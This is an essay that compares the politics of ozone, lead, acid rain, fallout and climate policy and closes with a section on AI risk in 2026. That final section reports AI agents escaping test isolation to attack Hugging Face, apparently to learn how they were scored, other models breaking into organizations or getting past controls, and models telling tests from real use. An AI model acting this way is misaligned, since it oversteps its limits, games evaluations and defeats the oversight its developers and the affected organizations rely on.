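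DeLay was the third-ranking Republican in the House. His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 475* (1995), had one operative sentence. Arizona went further and passed an act to legalize CFCs in the state, after its House voted on whether to secede from the Union. The governor called fears about ozone "hokey science" when he signed the act, according to Phoenix New Times' *Freon Easy*. The act had almost no effect because federal law still applied in Arizona.

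On September 20, 1995, Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, held a House hearing on ozone. NASA had warned in a February 1992 press release that an ozone hole might open over the northern hemisphere, but none did that winter. According to AIP's *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995), a report by a physicists' organization, the main claim by Representatives DeLay, Doolittle and Rohrabacher was that this false alarm had pushed the government into ending CFC production four years early. Singer, one of their witnesses, told them there was no scientific consensus on ozone depletion.

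Robert Watson, a White House science official who helped lead the international ozone reviews, replied that NASA had only described a possibility and that the decision rested on assessments by hundreds of scientists. He was right about the evidence, but the critics had a point about the timing, since Bush announced the earlier date about a week after the press release.

They had weaker arguments about the chemistry. When a Democrat asked Doolittle about the published research, he said he would not get involved in "peer-review mumbo-jumbo". The Government Accountability Project quotes this exchange from the hearing transcript, in a piece by a writer who had worked for the committee and strongly opposed its new leaders. Three weeks after the hearing, Rowland, Mario Molina and Paul Crutzen won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

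### Whether the producers saved the policy

None of the bills became law. The Spokesman-Review's *Delaying Cfc Ban Considered* called their prospects "problematic at best" the day after the hearing. One likely reason is that the chemical companies did not want them. Kevin Fay, who spoke for an alliance of 250 companies that made or used the chemicals, told the hearing that industry had once expected research to disprove the theory, but that its own scientists had taken part in the 1986 international review and concluded that the risk was real. Companies had since developed substitutes. Fay also accused political opportunists of exploiting the issue.

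DuPont had planned to stop making CFCs at the end of 1994, a year before the phaseout deadline, but the EPA asked it to continue so that drivers could refill their air conditioners. Delaying the phaseout to 2000 would have let cheap CFCs compete with the products that DuPont and others had spent years developing.

Opponents of the policy agreed about the companies' motives. In *Doomsday Déjà Vu*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Lieberman (1998) argued that the government had exaggerated the danger from ozone loss. But he wrote that CFC producers generally supported the phaseout because it moved customers from an old product to new and possibly more profitable ones. He added that users had little choice once the producers had agreed.

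Other things protected the phaseout too. Bill Clinton could have vetoed a repeal, and leaving the treaty would have exposed American exporters to its trade restrictions. Some Republicans, including Sherwood Boehlert of New York, disagreed with their colleagues. Boehlert told the hearing that policymakers had to use the best science available. Congress never voted on DeLay's or Doolittle's bill, so nobody can measure how much the companies' position mattered.

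Methyl bromide is a better test. Farmers used this ozone-destroying gas to kill pests in soil and stored grain. The Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol covered it along with CFCs, and the same panels of scientists assessed it. But strawberry and tomato growers had no substitute they considered as good, and they lobbied to keep it. In 1998 Congress postponed the American phaseout from 2001 to 2005, and Clinton signed the change. For 2005, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. Methyl bromide use eventually fell close to zero, but ozone policy had plainly weakened where an industry opposed it.

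Two months after the ozone hearing, Rohrabacher held another in the same series, on climate models. AIP's *Rohrabacher Challenges Implications of Global Warming* (1995) reports that he asked whether scientists were certain enough to justify changing millions of lives at great cost. He had raised much the same objection about ozone, but in the climate dispute most of the affected companies were on his side.

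### Money for doubt

One explanation for the climate divide is organized campaigns. *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (Justin Farrell, 2016) is a computer analysis of the topics in 40,785 texts that 164 skeptical organizations produced between 1993 and 2013. Groups that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations were more likely to write about the most divisive topics, such as whether carbon dioxide was harmful.

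This is evidence that funded groups behaved differently, but donors may have chosen groups that already wrote this way. It is also hard to tell how many voters the texts reached. The ozone dispute suggests that arguments alone were not enough. Singer and the George C. Marshall Institute, which supplied another of the 1995 witnesses, attacked both ozone and climate science but failed on ozone, where the main CFC producers opposed them.

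### Taking sides from party leaders

Most voters cannot check a climate model, so they may rely on politicians they trust. *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, 2018) examined over 8,000 newspaper and television stories on climate change. Politicians appeared much more often than organized skeptics, and Democrats were especially prominent. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) combined nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014 with news content. Skepticism tended to rise after Democrats had been in the news about climate change, which suggests that some Republicans were reacting against the messengers.

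Two other findings fit this account. McCright and Dunlap found that more educated Democrats were more concerned about global warming, but that this link was weaker or reversed among Republicans. Educated people follow politics more closely, so they are more likely to know what their party thinks. The sociologists Erik Johnson and Philip Schwadel studied the answers of more than 20,000 people from 1973 to 2014 and found that support for environmental spending fell under Democratic presidents, apparently because those presidents provoked Republican opposition, as Sorensen explains in *Public support for environmental spending hinges on White House*. Similarly, most of the Republican decline in the Gallup figures between 2001 and 2010 came after Barack Obama's election in 2008.

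However, Gore was a leading voice on ozone as well as climate, and ozone did not divide voters in this way. This may be because Republicans also heard Ronald Reagan and Bush support the ozone treaty. Party cues are therefore a good explanation of how the division spread to the public, but they don't explain why Republican leaders supported one policy and opposed the other.

### Where the coal and oil are

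Climate policy divided the parties partly because of where the fossil fuel industry is located. *Carbon Geography* (Cragg, Zhou and colleagues, 2013) compared carbon emissions per person across the country with votes in Congress. Conservative and poorer areas emitted more per person, and their representatives were much less likely to vote for limits. In 2009, 44 House Democrats voted against the Waxman–Markey emissions cap, many of them from places that depended on coal, oil or heavy industry.

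Areas that produce coal and oil have since become more Republican. In 1997 West Virginia had two Democratic senators, and one of them, Robert Byrd, led the opposition to Kyoto. Both of its senators are now Republicans. As similar areas changed hands, the regional dispute became a partisan one. This account also fits acid rain, which divided Congress by region when there were still many coal-state Democrats. It explains less well why Republican voters are also skeptical in places with no mines or oil wells.

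The companies that make substitutes for HFCs, by contrast, are spread across the country. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*, gives this as one reason both parties supported limits on HFCs in 2020.

### Disliking the remedy

People may also doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested this in *Solution Aversion* (2014). They showed volunteers the same scientific statement about rising temperatures, along with one of two remedies. When the remedy was regulation, such as a tax on emissions, 22 percent of Republicans agreed with the statement. When it was free-market innovation, 55 percent did. The remedy made no difference to Democrats. But the tendency is not limited to conservatives. In another experiment, people who favored gun control played down the risk of violent burglary if the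 proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

These experiments were small, with fewer than 200 people in each, and people who agree with a statement may not support a law. Ozone also fits this theory poorly. Banning a whole class of chemicals is heavy regulation, yet it did not turn most Republicans against the science. The scale of the intervention may matter more than its form. The CFC ban changed the chemicals inside refrigerators, while a serious limit on carbon dioxide affects fuel, cars and electricity bills.

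### When each issue reached Congress

Another possible explanation is that climate policy came to a vote too late to win support from both parties. Congress held its first hearings on CFCs in 1974, gave the EPA power over them in 1977 and wrote the phaseout into law in 1990, the last year before the parties' voters began to diverge on environmental spending. James Hansen testified on warming in 1988, but the Senate did not vote on a cap on greenhouse gases until October 2003, when it rejected one 55 to 43. By then members of the two parties were voting against each other on most subjects. On this account, any environmental problem still unsettled in the mid-1990s would have divided them.

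The dates fit the theory and help explain why a climate law would have been easier to pass in 1990 than in 2009. But the delay on climate was not pure chance. Congress settled ozone early partly because the producers of ozone-depleting chemicals had stopped fighting regulation, whereas the fossil fuel industry had strong reasons to keep fighting it. By this theory, a new limit on a greenhouse gas should also have been impossible by 2020, when the parties were further apart than ever.

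### Limits on HFCs since 2020

Congress passed such a limit that December, in the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act. Its sponsors were John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, and Tom Carper, a Democrat from Delaware. Both states had companies that stood to gain from HFC substitutes. More than thirty other senators cosponsored the act, about half from each party. Congress attached it to a large spending and pandemic relief bill, so there was no separate vote on it, and Donald Trump signed the package.

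The act reduces the supply of HFCs on a fixed schedule and lets the EPA decide which HFCs companies may use in new equipment. The EPA set limits on that equipment in 2023 under Joe Biden and relaxed several of them in May 2026 under Donald Trump.

The limits apply to a refrigerant's global warming potential, which compares its heating effect with that of the same weight of carbon dioxide. For new supermarket systems, the EPA raised the limit from 150 or 300, depending on the equipment, to 1,400 until 2032. It raised the limit for cold-storage warehouses to 700. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) estimates savings of $976 million by 2050 and says the agency still meets all the requirements of the 2020 law. In the final rule, however, the EPA calls the law "inherently inflationary". The agency did not put a dollar value on the added emissions or on the losses of manufacturers that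 had already invested in new equipment.

Those manufacturers objected. Hillphoenix had tripled its workforce at a Georgia factory to build refrigeration systems that use carbon dioxide instead of HFCs. John Hurst, who heads the alliance Fay spoke for in 1995, told Chemnick that the EPA was rewarding companies that had not invested and punishing those that had. Even an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute estimated that consumers would save only about $2 a year, according to Common Dreams' *They're Called 'Super Pollutants'*.

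In June, groups of distributors and contractors, including HARDI, sued to restore the stricter limits on commercial refrigeration. They argued that the EPA was increasing demand for HFCs while the law reduced the supply, and that by the agency's own estimate this would raise refrigerant prices 12 to 24 percent by 2029 (HARDI, 2026). Nineteen attorneys general and New York City sued in July (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison sues Trump Administration over rule that weakens regulation*, 2026). One manufacturer, Alta Refrigeration, sued because it thought the EPA had not relaxed the rules enough (McKenna, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, 2026).

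Producer support seems to protect a law better than it protects a regulation. In 1995 the producers' opponents needed Congress to pass a new law, and they failed. In 2026 the EPA changed the equipment rules without Congress, against the wishes of most manufacturers. The supermarkets that buy the equipment wanted more time, and the administration was looking for ways to promise cheaper groceries.

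The law itself may also face a challenge. Kurt (2026) reports in *21 States, Other Prominent Parties, File SCOTUS Briefs in 'Choice Refrigerants' Case* that 21 states urged the Supreme Court in April 2026 to hear a refrigerant company's case against the EPA's powers under the 2020 act. Another group of states is suing to keep the equipment limits strict, so HFCs may be starting to divide state governments as carbon dioxide has.

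Bipartisan support for the original ozone policy looks secure, since no American company has a reason to bring CFCs back. Support for the HFC limits is less certain. HFC supply is due to fall from 60 percent of the baseline to 30 percent in 2029, while supermarkets can keep installing equipment that uses the older gases until 2032. If prices then rise sharply, Congress will have to decide whether to keep the schedule it wrote in 2020.

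## Which explanations fit all the cases

Partisan sorting does not block every environmental law, since Congress limited HFCs in 2020, when the parties were further apart than ever. Each of the other four explanations also has at least one case against it. The scores below apply to the main decision in each case: the 1963 test ban, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the American lead limits of 1973 to 1985, the 1990 acid-rain law, the American fights over Kyoto and the 2009 climate bill, and the Pentagon's response to nuclear winter in 1985 and 1986.

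| | Cheap substitute | Industry had reason to accept | Visible harm | Support in both parties | Strong treaty terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fallout** | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Durable |
| **Ozone** | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Durable |
| **Lead** | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No treaty | Durable |
| **Acid rain** | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No treaty | Durable |
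| **Climate** | No | No | Partly | No | No | Stalled |
| **Nuclear winter** | No | No | No | No vote | No treaty | Stalled |

Several of these scores are open to argument:

- **Fallout:** The "industry" here is the weapons laboratories, which kept their work by testing underground. People could see the radiation sickness on the *Lucky Dragon* but not the cancers from small doses. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests, but the treaty had no penalties.
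- **Ozone:** Substitutes were on sale for spray cans but only expected for refrigerators. The hole had opened, but the negotiators left it out of their calculations.
- **Lead:** The additive makers fought the limits, while General Motors and the large refiners had reasons to want them.
- **Acid rain:** Western coal mines gained customers and eastern mines lost them.
- **Climate:** Heat waves and storms are visible but also happen without warming. The parties agreed in 1997, but only in opposing Kyoto's terms. Kyoto's penalty was easy to escape.

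Visible harm does not separate the successes from the failures well, because the lead limits lasted without it. Treaty terms cannot explain the two successes that had no treaty. The other three explanations fit all six cases, which are too few to tell them apart. Comparing pairs of similar cases helps a little more.

### Four pairs

Fallout and nuclear winter are both effects of nuclear weapons, and the same armed forces had to accept any limits. In 1963 they could move their tests underground, but in 1985 nobody could offer them another deterrent they trusted. This supports the explanation that findings lead to durable policy when a substitute is available. The evidence also differed, because strontium from fallout had already been found in milk, while nuclear winter was a calculated prediction. The 1978 aerosol ban suggests that the substitute mattered more, since the ban was also based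 on a calculation and other propellants were available.

Coal companies and utilities opposed limits on both sulfur and carbon dioxide, and Congress considered tradable permits for both. Most House Republicans voted for the sulfur law in 1990, and almost none voted for the carbon bill in 2009. The sulfur law divided the coal industry, but the parties had also moved apart by 2009. The HFC law passed in an even more divided Congress with the producers' support, which suggests that industry's position mattered more than party division.

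The lead and ozone cases allow a comparison between Ethyl, which depended on its product, and DuPont, which did not. The federal health rule on lead came 49 years after the first deaths among lead workers, while the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first CFC paper. But the lead rule came only eight years after Patterson's 1965 paper. The lead industry paid for most of the research, so its greatest success may have been delaying the finding.

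DuPont complicates this pair because it also made the lead additive and joined Ethyl in suing the EPA over the lead limits. Having many other products did not make it cooperative then, so the prospect of selling the replacement probably mattered more.

Britain resisted CFC controls that the United States wanted, then supported greenhouse gas limits that the United States refused. It is therefore hard to argue that one country simply cared more about the environment. Sunstein points to differences in what each country stood to lose. He cites Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates of the damage from 2.5°C of warming:

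| | Loss of national income |
|---|---|
| **India** | 4.93% |
| **Western Europe** | 2.83% |
| **United States** | 0.45% |
| **China** | 0.22% |
| **Russia** | −0.65% (a gain) |

### National costs and benefits

Sunstein argues that governments mostly follow their own country's perceived costs and benefits. This would explain why China and India refused limits under Kyoto, why Britain and the United States swapped positions, and why many countries promised little under Kyoto beyond what economic changes had already achieved.

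Sunstein allows two exceptions. A country that expects to gain from a treaty may still refuse if well-organized private groups persuade it to, and a country that expects to lose may join if its public demands it. These exceptions are realistic, but they make the thesis hard to refute. He already needs the first one to explain Britain's position on ozone, because he attributes that position to the interests of Imperial Chemical Industries, whose losses are not the same as the country's.

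Scott Barrett, whose work Sunstein draws on, puts more weight on enforcement and on leakage, the risk that polluting factories move to countries outside a treaty. The EPA's ozone figures suggest that both are right, since about 62 percent of the benefits the United States expected from the treaty depended on other countries. National interest explains why Americans wanted a treaty, and the trade rules Barrett emphasizes help explain why other countries joined.

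Two replies appeared alongside a shorter version of Sunstein's article in 2008. Daniel Magraw, a government official from 1992 to 2001 who later ran an environmental law group, argues in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* that cost-benefit analysis had little influence on American policy toward Kyoto. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation, politicians' ties to oil and coal, bitter partisanship and the Senate's two-thirds rule. His best example is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the Senate did not approve even though the military, industry, environmentalists, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush all supported it.

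The title comes from a White House ceremony in 2001, where one of Magraw's staff asked Bush why he would not sign Kyoto. Bush reportedly answered that it wouldn't be cool. Magraw heard this from three people who were there, but they remembered the wording differently. The story is weak evidence, because a president who had studied the costs might also have brushed off the question.

Peter Orszag, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, and his adviser Terry Dinan accept that perceived costs and benefits matter. In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* they object to Sunstein's remedy, a worldwide permit market generous enough to attract China. If China received enough permits to cover its expected growth, the United States would receive fewer and have to buy more, which would make the treaty less attractive to the United States.

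Orszag and Dinan also think Sunstein's figures understate the value of avoiding a catastrophe. Nordhaus and Boyer had converted a small chance of losing a quarter of the world's income into a modest, certain loss, so a 2 percent chance would count as a loss of 0.5 percent. But homeowners willingly pay more for fire insurance than their average loss from fires. A government that thought this way would value emissions cuts more highly without learning any new science. Sunstein could reply that his thesis concerns what officials believed at the time, but the benefits they perceive depend partly on how they choose to think about risk, which his thesis does not explain.

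Some outcomes are hard to fit into the thesis. In 1990 some economists expected the acid-rain law's benefits to roughly equal its costs, yet the House passed its version 401–21. American climate rules have changed with each recent change of party in the White House, far faster than any estimates of the national interest have changed.

Sunstein calls California's 2006 climate law a "valuable challenge" to his account. The law required the state to return to its 1990 emissions by 2020, about 25 percent below the expected level. On its own, this would do almost nothing to slow warming, so Californians would pay and get no direct benefit. Sunstein suggested that the state was gambling on new technology and on others following its example, and that it might relax the law if cheap substitutes did not appear. California met the target four years early and adopted a stricter one for 2030. Cheaper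 clean energy helps explain why the law lasted, but not why legislators passed it in 2006.

### A vivid image and a measured cause

In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar tried to explain why the public understood something about ozone but much less about climate. People already knew from popular culture what it meant for a shield to fail and let in dangerous rays, and the threat felt immediate. Climate change had no familiar image like this and seemed far away.

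People learned little science from the image. *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* reports that eight out of ten Spaniards think the ozone hole is the main physical cause of climate change. An image can make people worry about a problem without showing them which remedy to support.

Disasters can change policy more directly. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", sudden disasters such as earthquakes and oil spills that draw attention to a problem. According to Birkland, the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil-spill legislation. But in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he found that organized groups often try to expand or contain an issue after such an event. The lead companies contained the issue after the deaths of 1924, and a committee cleared their product fifteen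 months later.

Measurements that tied a harm to one cause made it very hard for companies to keep blaming something else, even though few people found them moving in the way a vivid image can be. Blood lead rose and fell with gasoline use, and chlorine monoxide rose where Antarctic ozone fell. In both cases the first rules came before the clearest measurements, and much stricter rules came after them. Climate scientists have similar evidence, since the lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere has cooled, a pattern that a brighter sun would not produce. American climate policy was reversed anyway, so good measurements are not enough when an industry has no acceptable alternative.

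### What other treaties show

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better studies. Only trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments intended. Environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties showed no measurable effect on average.

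For treaties outside trade and finance, the researchers compared four features: ways to file complaints, outside oversight, transparency rules and enforcement, such as fines or expulsion. Only enforcement showed promise, according to Poirier and Hoffman's summary, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties negotiated in larger groups also seemed to achieve less, perhaps because negotiators weaken the terms until everyone can agree. These results fit the Montreal Protocol, which had a trade ban, and the Paris Agreement, which relies on transparency among nearly 200 countries.

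The average can hide successes like Montreal, and researchers can disagree about a single treaty. Isaksen (2018) cites three studies that found no effect from the Helsinki Protocol on sulfur, but Isaksen's own analysis suggests that Helsinki and two related treaties substantially reduced pollution. *Environmental cooperation* (Sandler 2017) also treats Helsinki as a success. Each researcher's conclusion depends on how much they think countries would have emitted without the treaty.

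The enforcement result is also hard to interpret because, as Mitchell points out, the difficulty of a problem influences the treaty. He expects governments to use sanctions when every country both causes and suffers the harm, and payments when upstream countries pollute those downstream. *Intergovernmental institutions* notes that agreement is easier in the first situation. Treaties with sanctions may therefore look effective partly because they deal with easier problems. But sanctions could also look less effective than they are, if governments reserve them for problems where the temptation to cheat is greatest.

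Poirier and Hoffman found larger effects when studies measured them from a treaty's signing rather than its ratification or entry into force. They suggest that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave. Governments may instead sign when they have already decided to change. Mitchell wants a comparison of near-identical problems, and HFCs come closest to providing one. HFC consumption kept growing under Kyoto and fell only in 2024, after the Montreal Protocol's members had set binding limits. Emissions take longer to respond because old equipment keeps leaking. The comparison suggests that treaty design matters, though probably less than the difficulty of the problem.

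### When the rule comes before the substitute

Whether a case counts as having substitutes depends on the year. For refrigerators, the ozone case would score a "no" in 1980 and a "yes" in 1992, in large part because of regulation. Lead followed a similar path. Smog rules led General Motors to oppose leaded fuel, and the large refiners later defended limits they had already paid to meet.

This reversed causation also weakens Sunstein's comparison. The Montreal Protocol's low expected cost helped bring about the treaty, but it was also a result of earlier policy. The EPA could expect a cost of only $21 billion partly because the United States had already dealt with spray cans.

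Regulation does not always produce a substitute. Utilities got cheap low-sulfur coal mainly because Congress freed railroads to set their own rates, and the armed forces developed underground testing before the test ban. Carbon capture has stayed expensive despite decades of use. Sunstein favors limits that tighten gradually, as they did for lead and CFCs, to give companies time to adapt. He cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who argued that a sudden shock might be needed to make companies innovate. The cases here favor gradual limits, but only if companies believe the limits will tighten, since DuPont dropped most of its research on CFC substitutes when it stopped believing that.

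### The order of events

The cases suggest a rough sequence:

1. Scientists identify a cause, and the government limits the use that is easiest to replace.
2. Companies develop substitutes for the harder uses because they expect more limits.
3. Some former opponents find that they can profit from the change, or at least live with it, and the opposition splits.
4. Both parties can then support a stricter rule, and better measurements make it harder to delay.
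5. Trade rules and payments bring in other countries if the problem crosses borders.

Ozone fits the sequence best, and lead fits the first four steps fairly well. Acid rain and the test ban start at the third step, with substitutes that already existed. Nuclear winter never reached the first step because nobody could identify a use that would be easy to give up.

American climate policy fits worst. Subsidies in Germany, China and the United States made solar power cheap, so the second step largely happened, but the opposition did not split enough. Cheap solar created new companies that wanted climate policy, but the old ones still had as much to lose. Congress cut the American subsidies in 2025.

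## AI risk: the evidence, the industry and the politics in 2026

Several companies are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that they say could escape human control or help people carry out devastating attacks. As of December 2026, governments are still deciding how to respond, so nobody can yet judge whether the warnings succeeded. But it is already possible to check whether AI meets the conditions that mattered in the earlier cases.

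### Attacks, tests and forecasts

By October 2026, the AI Incident Database had recorded more than 260 cases that year of AI systems causing harm or nearly doing so, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). That total combines very different harms and probably rises with press attention, so it is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

The most alarming case came in July, when AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in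 on July 16, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic, a rival, then disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests.

These attacks resemble the *Lucky Dragon* accident more than the strontium in children's teeth. Their cause is certain and they surprised the people responsible, but one accident is weak evidence about a much larger danger of a different kind.

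The closest match to the tooth survey is a test that researchers repeat on one model after another. In September the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Like the rise in strontium levels, this is a measured increase in something that could cause harm, but how much harm will follow is unknown. The comparison also covers only two models, and a model, unlike a tooth, can behave differently when it is examined. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which over 100 experts wrote for governments, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss dangerous behavior.

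Like nuclear winter, a permanent loss of control over AI has never happened, and the prediction depends on a chain of steps. AI systems would have to become much more capable, act against their developers' intentions, get around safeguards and then defeat attempts to stop them. The International AI Safety Report judged in February that existing systems could not do all this. AI researchers can test the early steps on a small scale, whereas nuclear winter researchers cannot burn a city to measure the soot. The July attack involved two of these early steps, because the agents did something OpenAI had not intended and got past its isolation measures.

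Forecasts of human extinction from AI differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of it happening by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting events, put it at 0.38 percent. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap.

Experts also disagree about timing. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to outperform nearly all professionals at most desk work by about 2050, assuming it does so this century. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, gave roughly a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These are different milestones, but politicians can use the forecasts to justify either waiting or hurrying. Governments limited fallout and CFCs while scientists still disagreed about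 the size of the harm, so disagreement does not make policy impossible.

### Companies that ask to be slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing except AI, so they resemble Ethyl more than DuPont. Ethyl fought every limit on its lead additive. Yet the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that leaders of AI companies are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

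Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the best-known appeal in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

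The companies have also stopped some of their own work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. After another agent got past its controls in September, the company paused most work on its most capable models. It also shelved a model due for release in October. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

The AI companies lost something by pausing, but the pauses are much weaker than DuPont's 1988 decision to give up CFCs for good. The companies stopped for weeks or until they had better safeguards, and kept selling their existing models. In February, Anthropic had also dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over competitors.

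AI money went to both sides of the 2026 congressional elections. Much of it went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The figures below are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Stricter rules | Light federal rules |
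| **Backers include** | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman |
| **Spending** | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| **Candidates elected to Congress** | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

OpenAI's position on regulation was unclear. In September the company called for mandatory national regulation, but its president, Greg Brockman, had earlier given $25 million to a group that wanted as little regulation as possible. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of the same size after OpenAI employees protested.

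The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a June primary. It spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million for him. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an Intercept analysis which found that the two biggest AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and then largely stopped, with only 5 percent of their direct spending going to contested general elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counted AI and cryptocurrency groups together and found that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

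A cynical explanation for the calls for regulation is that a company already ahead can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, and that a slower race would help it keep its position. Warnings that a product is dangerously powerful also advertise its power to investors. Large oil refiners defended limits on lead in gasoline partly because those limits hurt their small rivals.

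The main bill in Congress does not fit this explanation well, because it covers only developers of the very largest models. The companies' support could also be useful even if it were self-interested, since DuPont expected to gain from a treaty too. The more serious problem is that DuPont could make money from the replacement, while OpenAI and Anthropic still depend on selling the product they are warning about. They have good reason to support inspections and a slower pace for everyone, but much less reason to support a rule that would stop them from selling their best models.

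### Are the parties dividing?

In 2021 Republicans worried more about AI than Democrats did, but Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that this has reversed. The table gives the share of each party, including independents who lean toward it, who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
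| **Republicans** | 45% | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| **Democrats** | 31% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Most of the recent change came from the most ideological voters. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fallen 14 points among conservative Republicans. Moderates in both parties have hardly moved. The gap between the parties is 7 points, still smaller than the gap on global warming in 2001, before that gap widened.

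Opinions of government have moved faster. Between 2024 and February 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70 to 61 percent, while the share of Democrats rose from 54 to 74 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president during that period, so many people were probably judging the president more than the technology.

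Majorities in both parties still want more control over AI:

- In a September poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Similar shares of both wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, and 39 percent of all adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.
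- In Georgia, 82 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution found.
- In a national survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, two-thirds of Americans said the government had done too little, with almost no difference between the parties, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*.

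Congress has not divided neatly by party either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a Republican budget bill. The leading House bill on the most powerful models, the FRONTIER Act, comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

Republicans disagree mainly about whether states may regulate AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants his state to make AI companies publish safety plans and report incidents. He objected to a proposal to block state rules for three years, saying that three years is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor,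 but he then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

Democrats are divided too. Some took money from Leading the Future, while many campaigned against the industry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how candidates in Texas, Ohio and elsewhere used anger about AI data centers. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Incoming committee leaders have promised investigations, but some have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take power from their committees.

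Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is weak evidence that voters want action on catastrophic risk, because the question combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose for their demand for electricity and water.

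Committed voters have begun to divide by party on AI, but opinion on most proposals for regulation has not yet split this way. Voters followed their party leaders on climate, and leaders are now dividing over AI in a similar way. Trump opposes most new rules, while Democrats have just won an election in which many of them attacked AI companies. If the new majority treats regulation as a way to punish Trump's donors, Republicans who now support regulation will find it harder to keep doing so.

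### Laws, promises and talks

Most of the binding rules on AI are too new for anyone to call them durable.

| Measure | Binding? | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, 2024** | Yes | The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, but added new bans |
| **Colorado, 2024** | Yes | The state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026 |
| **California, 2025** | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
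| **New York, 2025** | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| **White House accord, September 2026** | No | Six companies signed |
| **US–China dialogue, September 2026** | No | Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in November |

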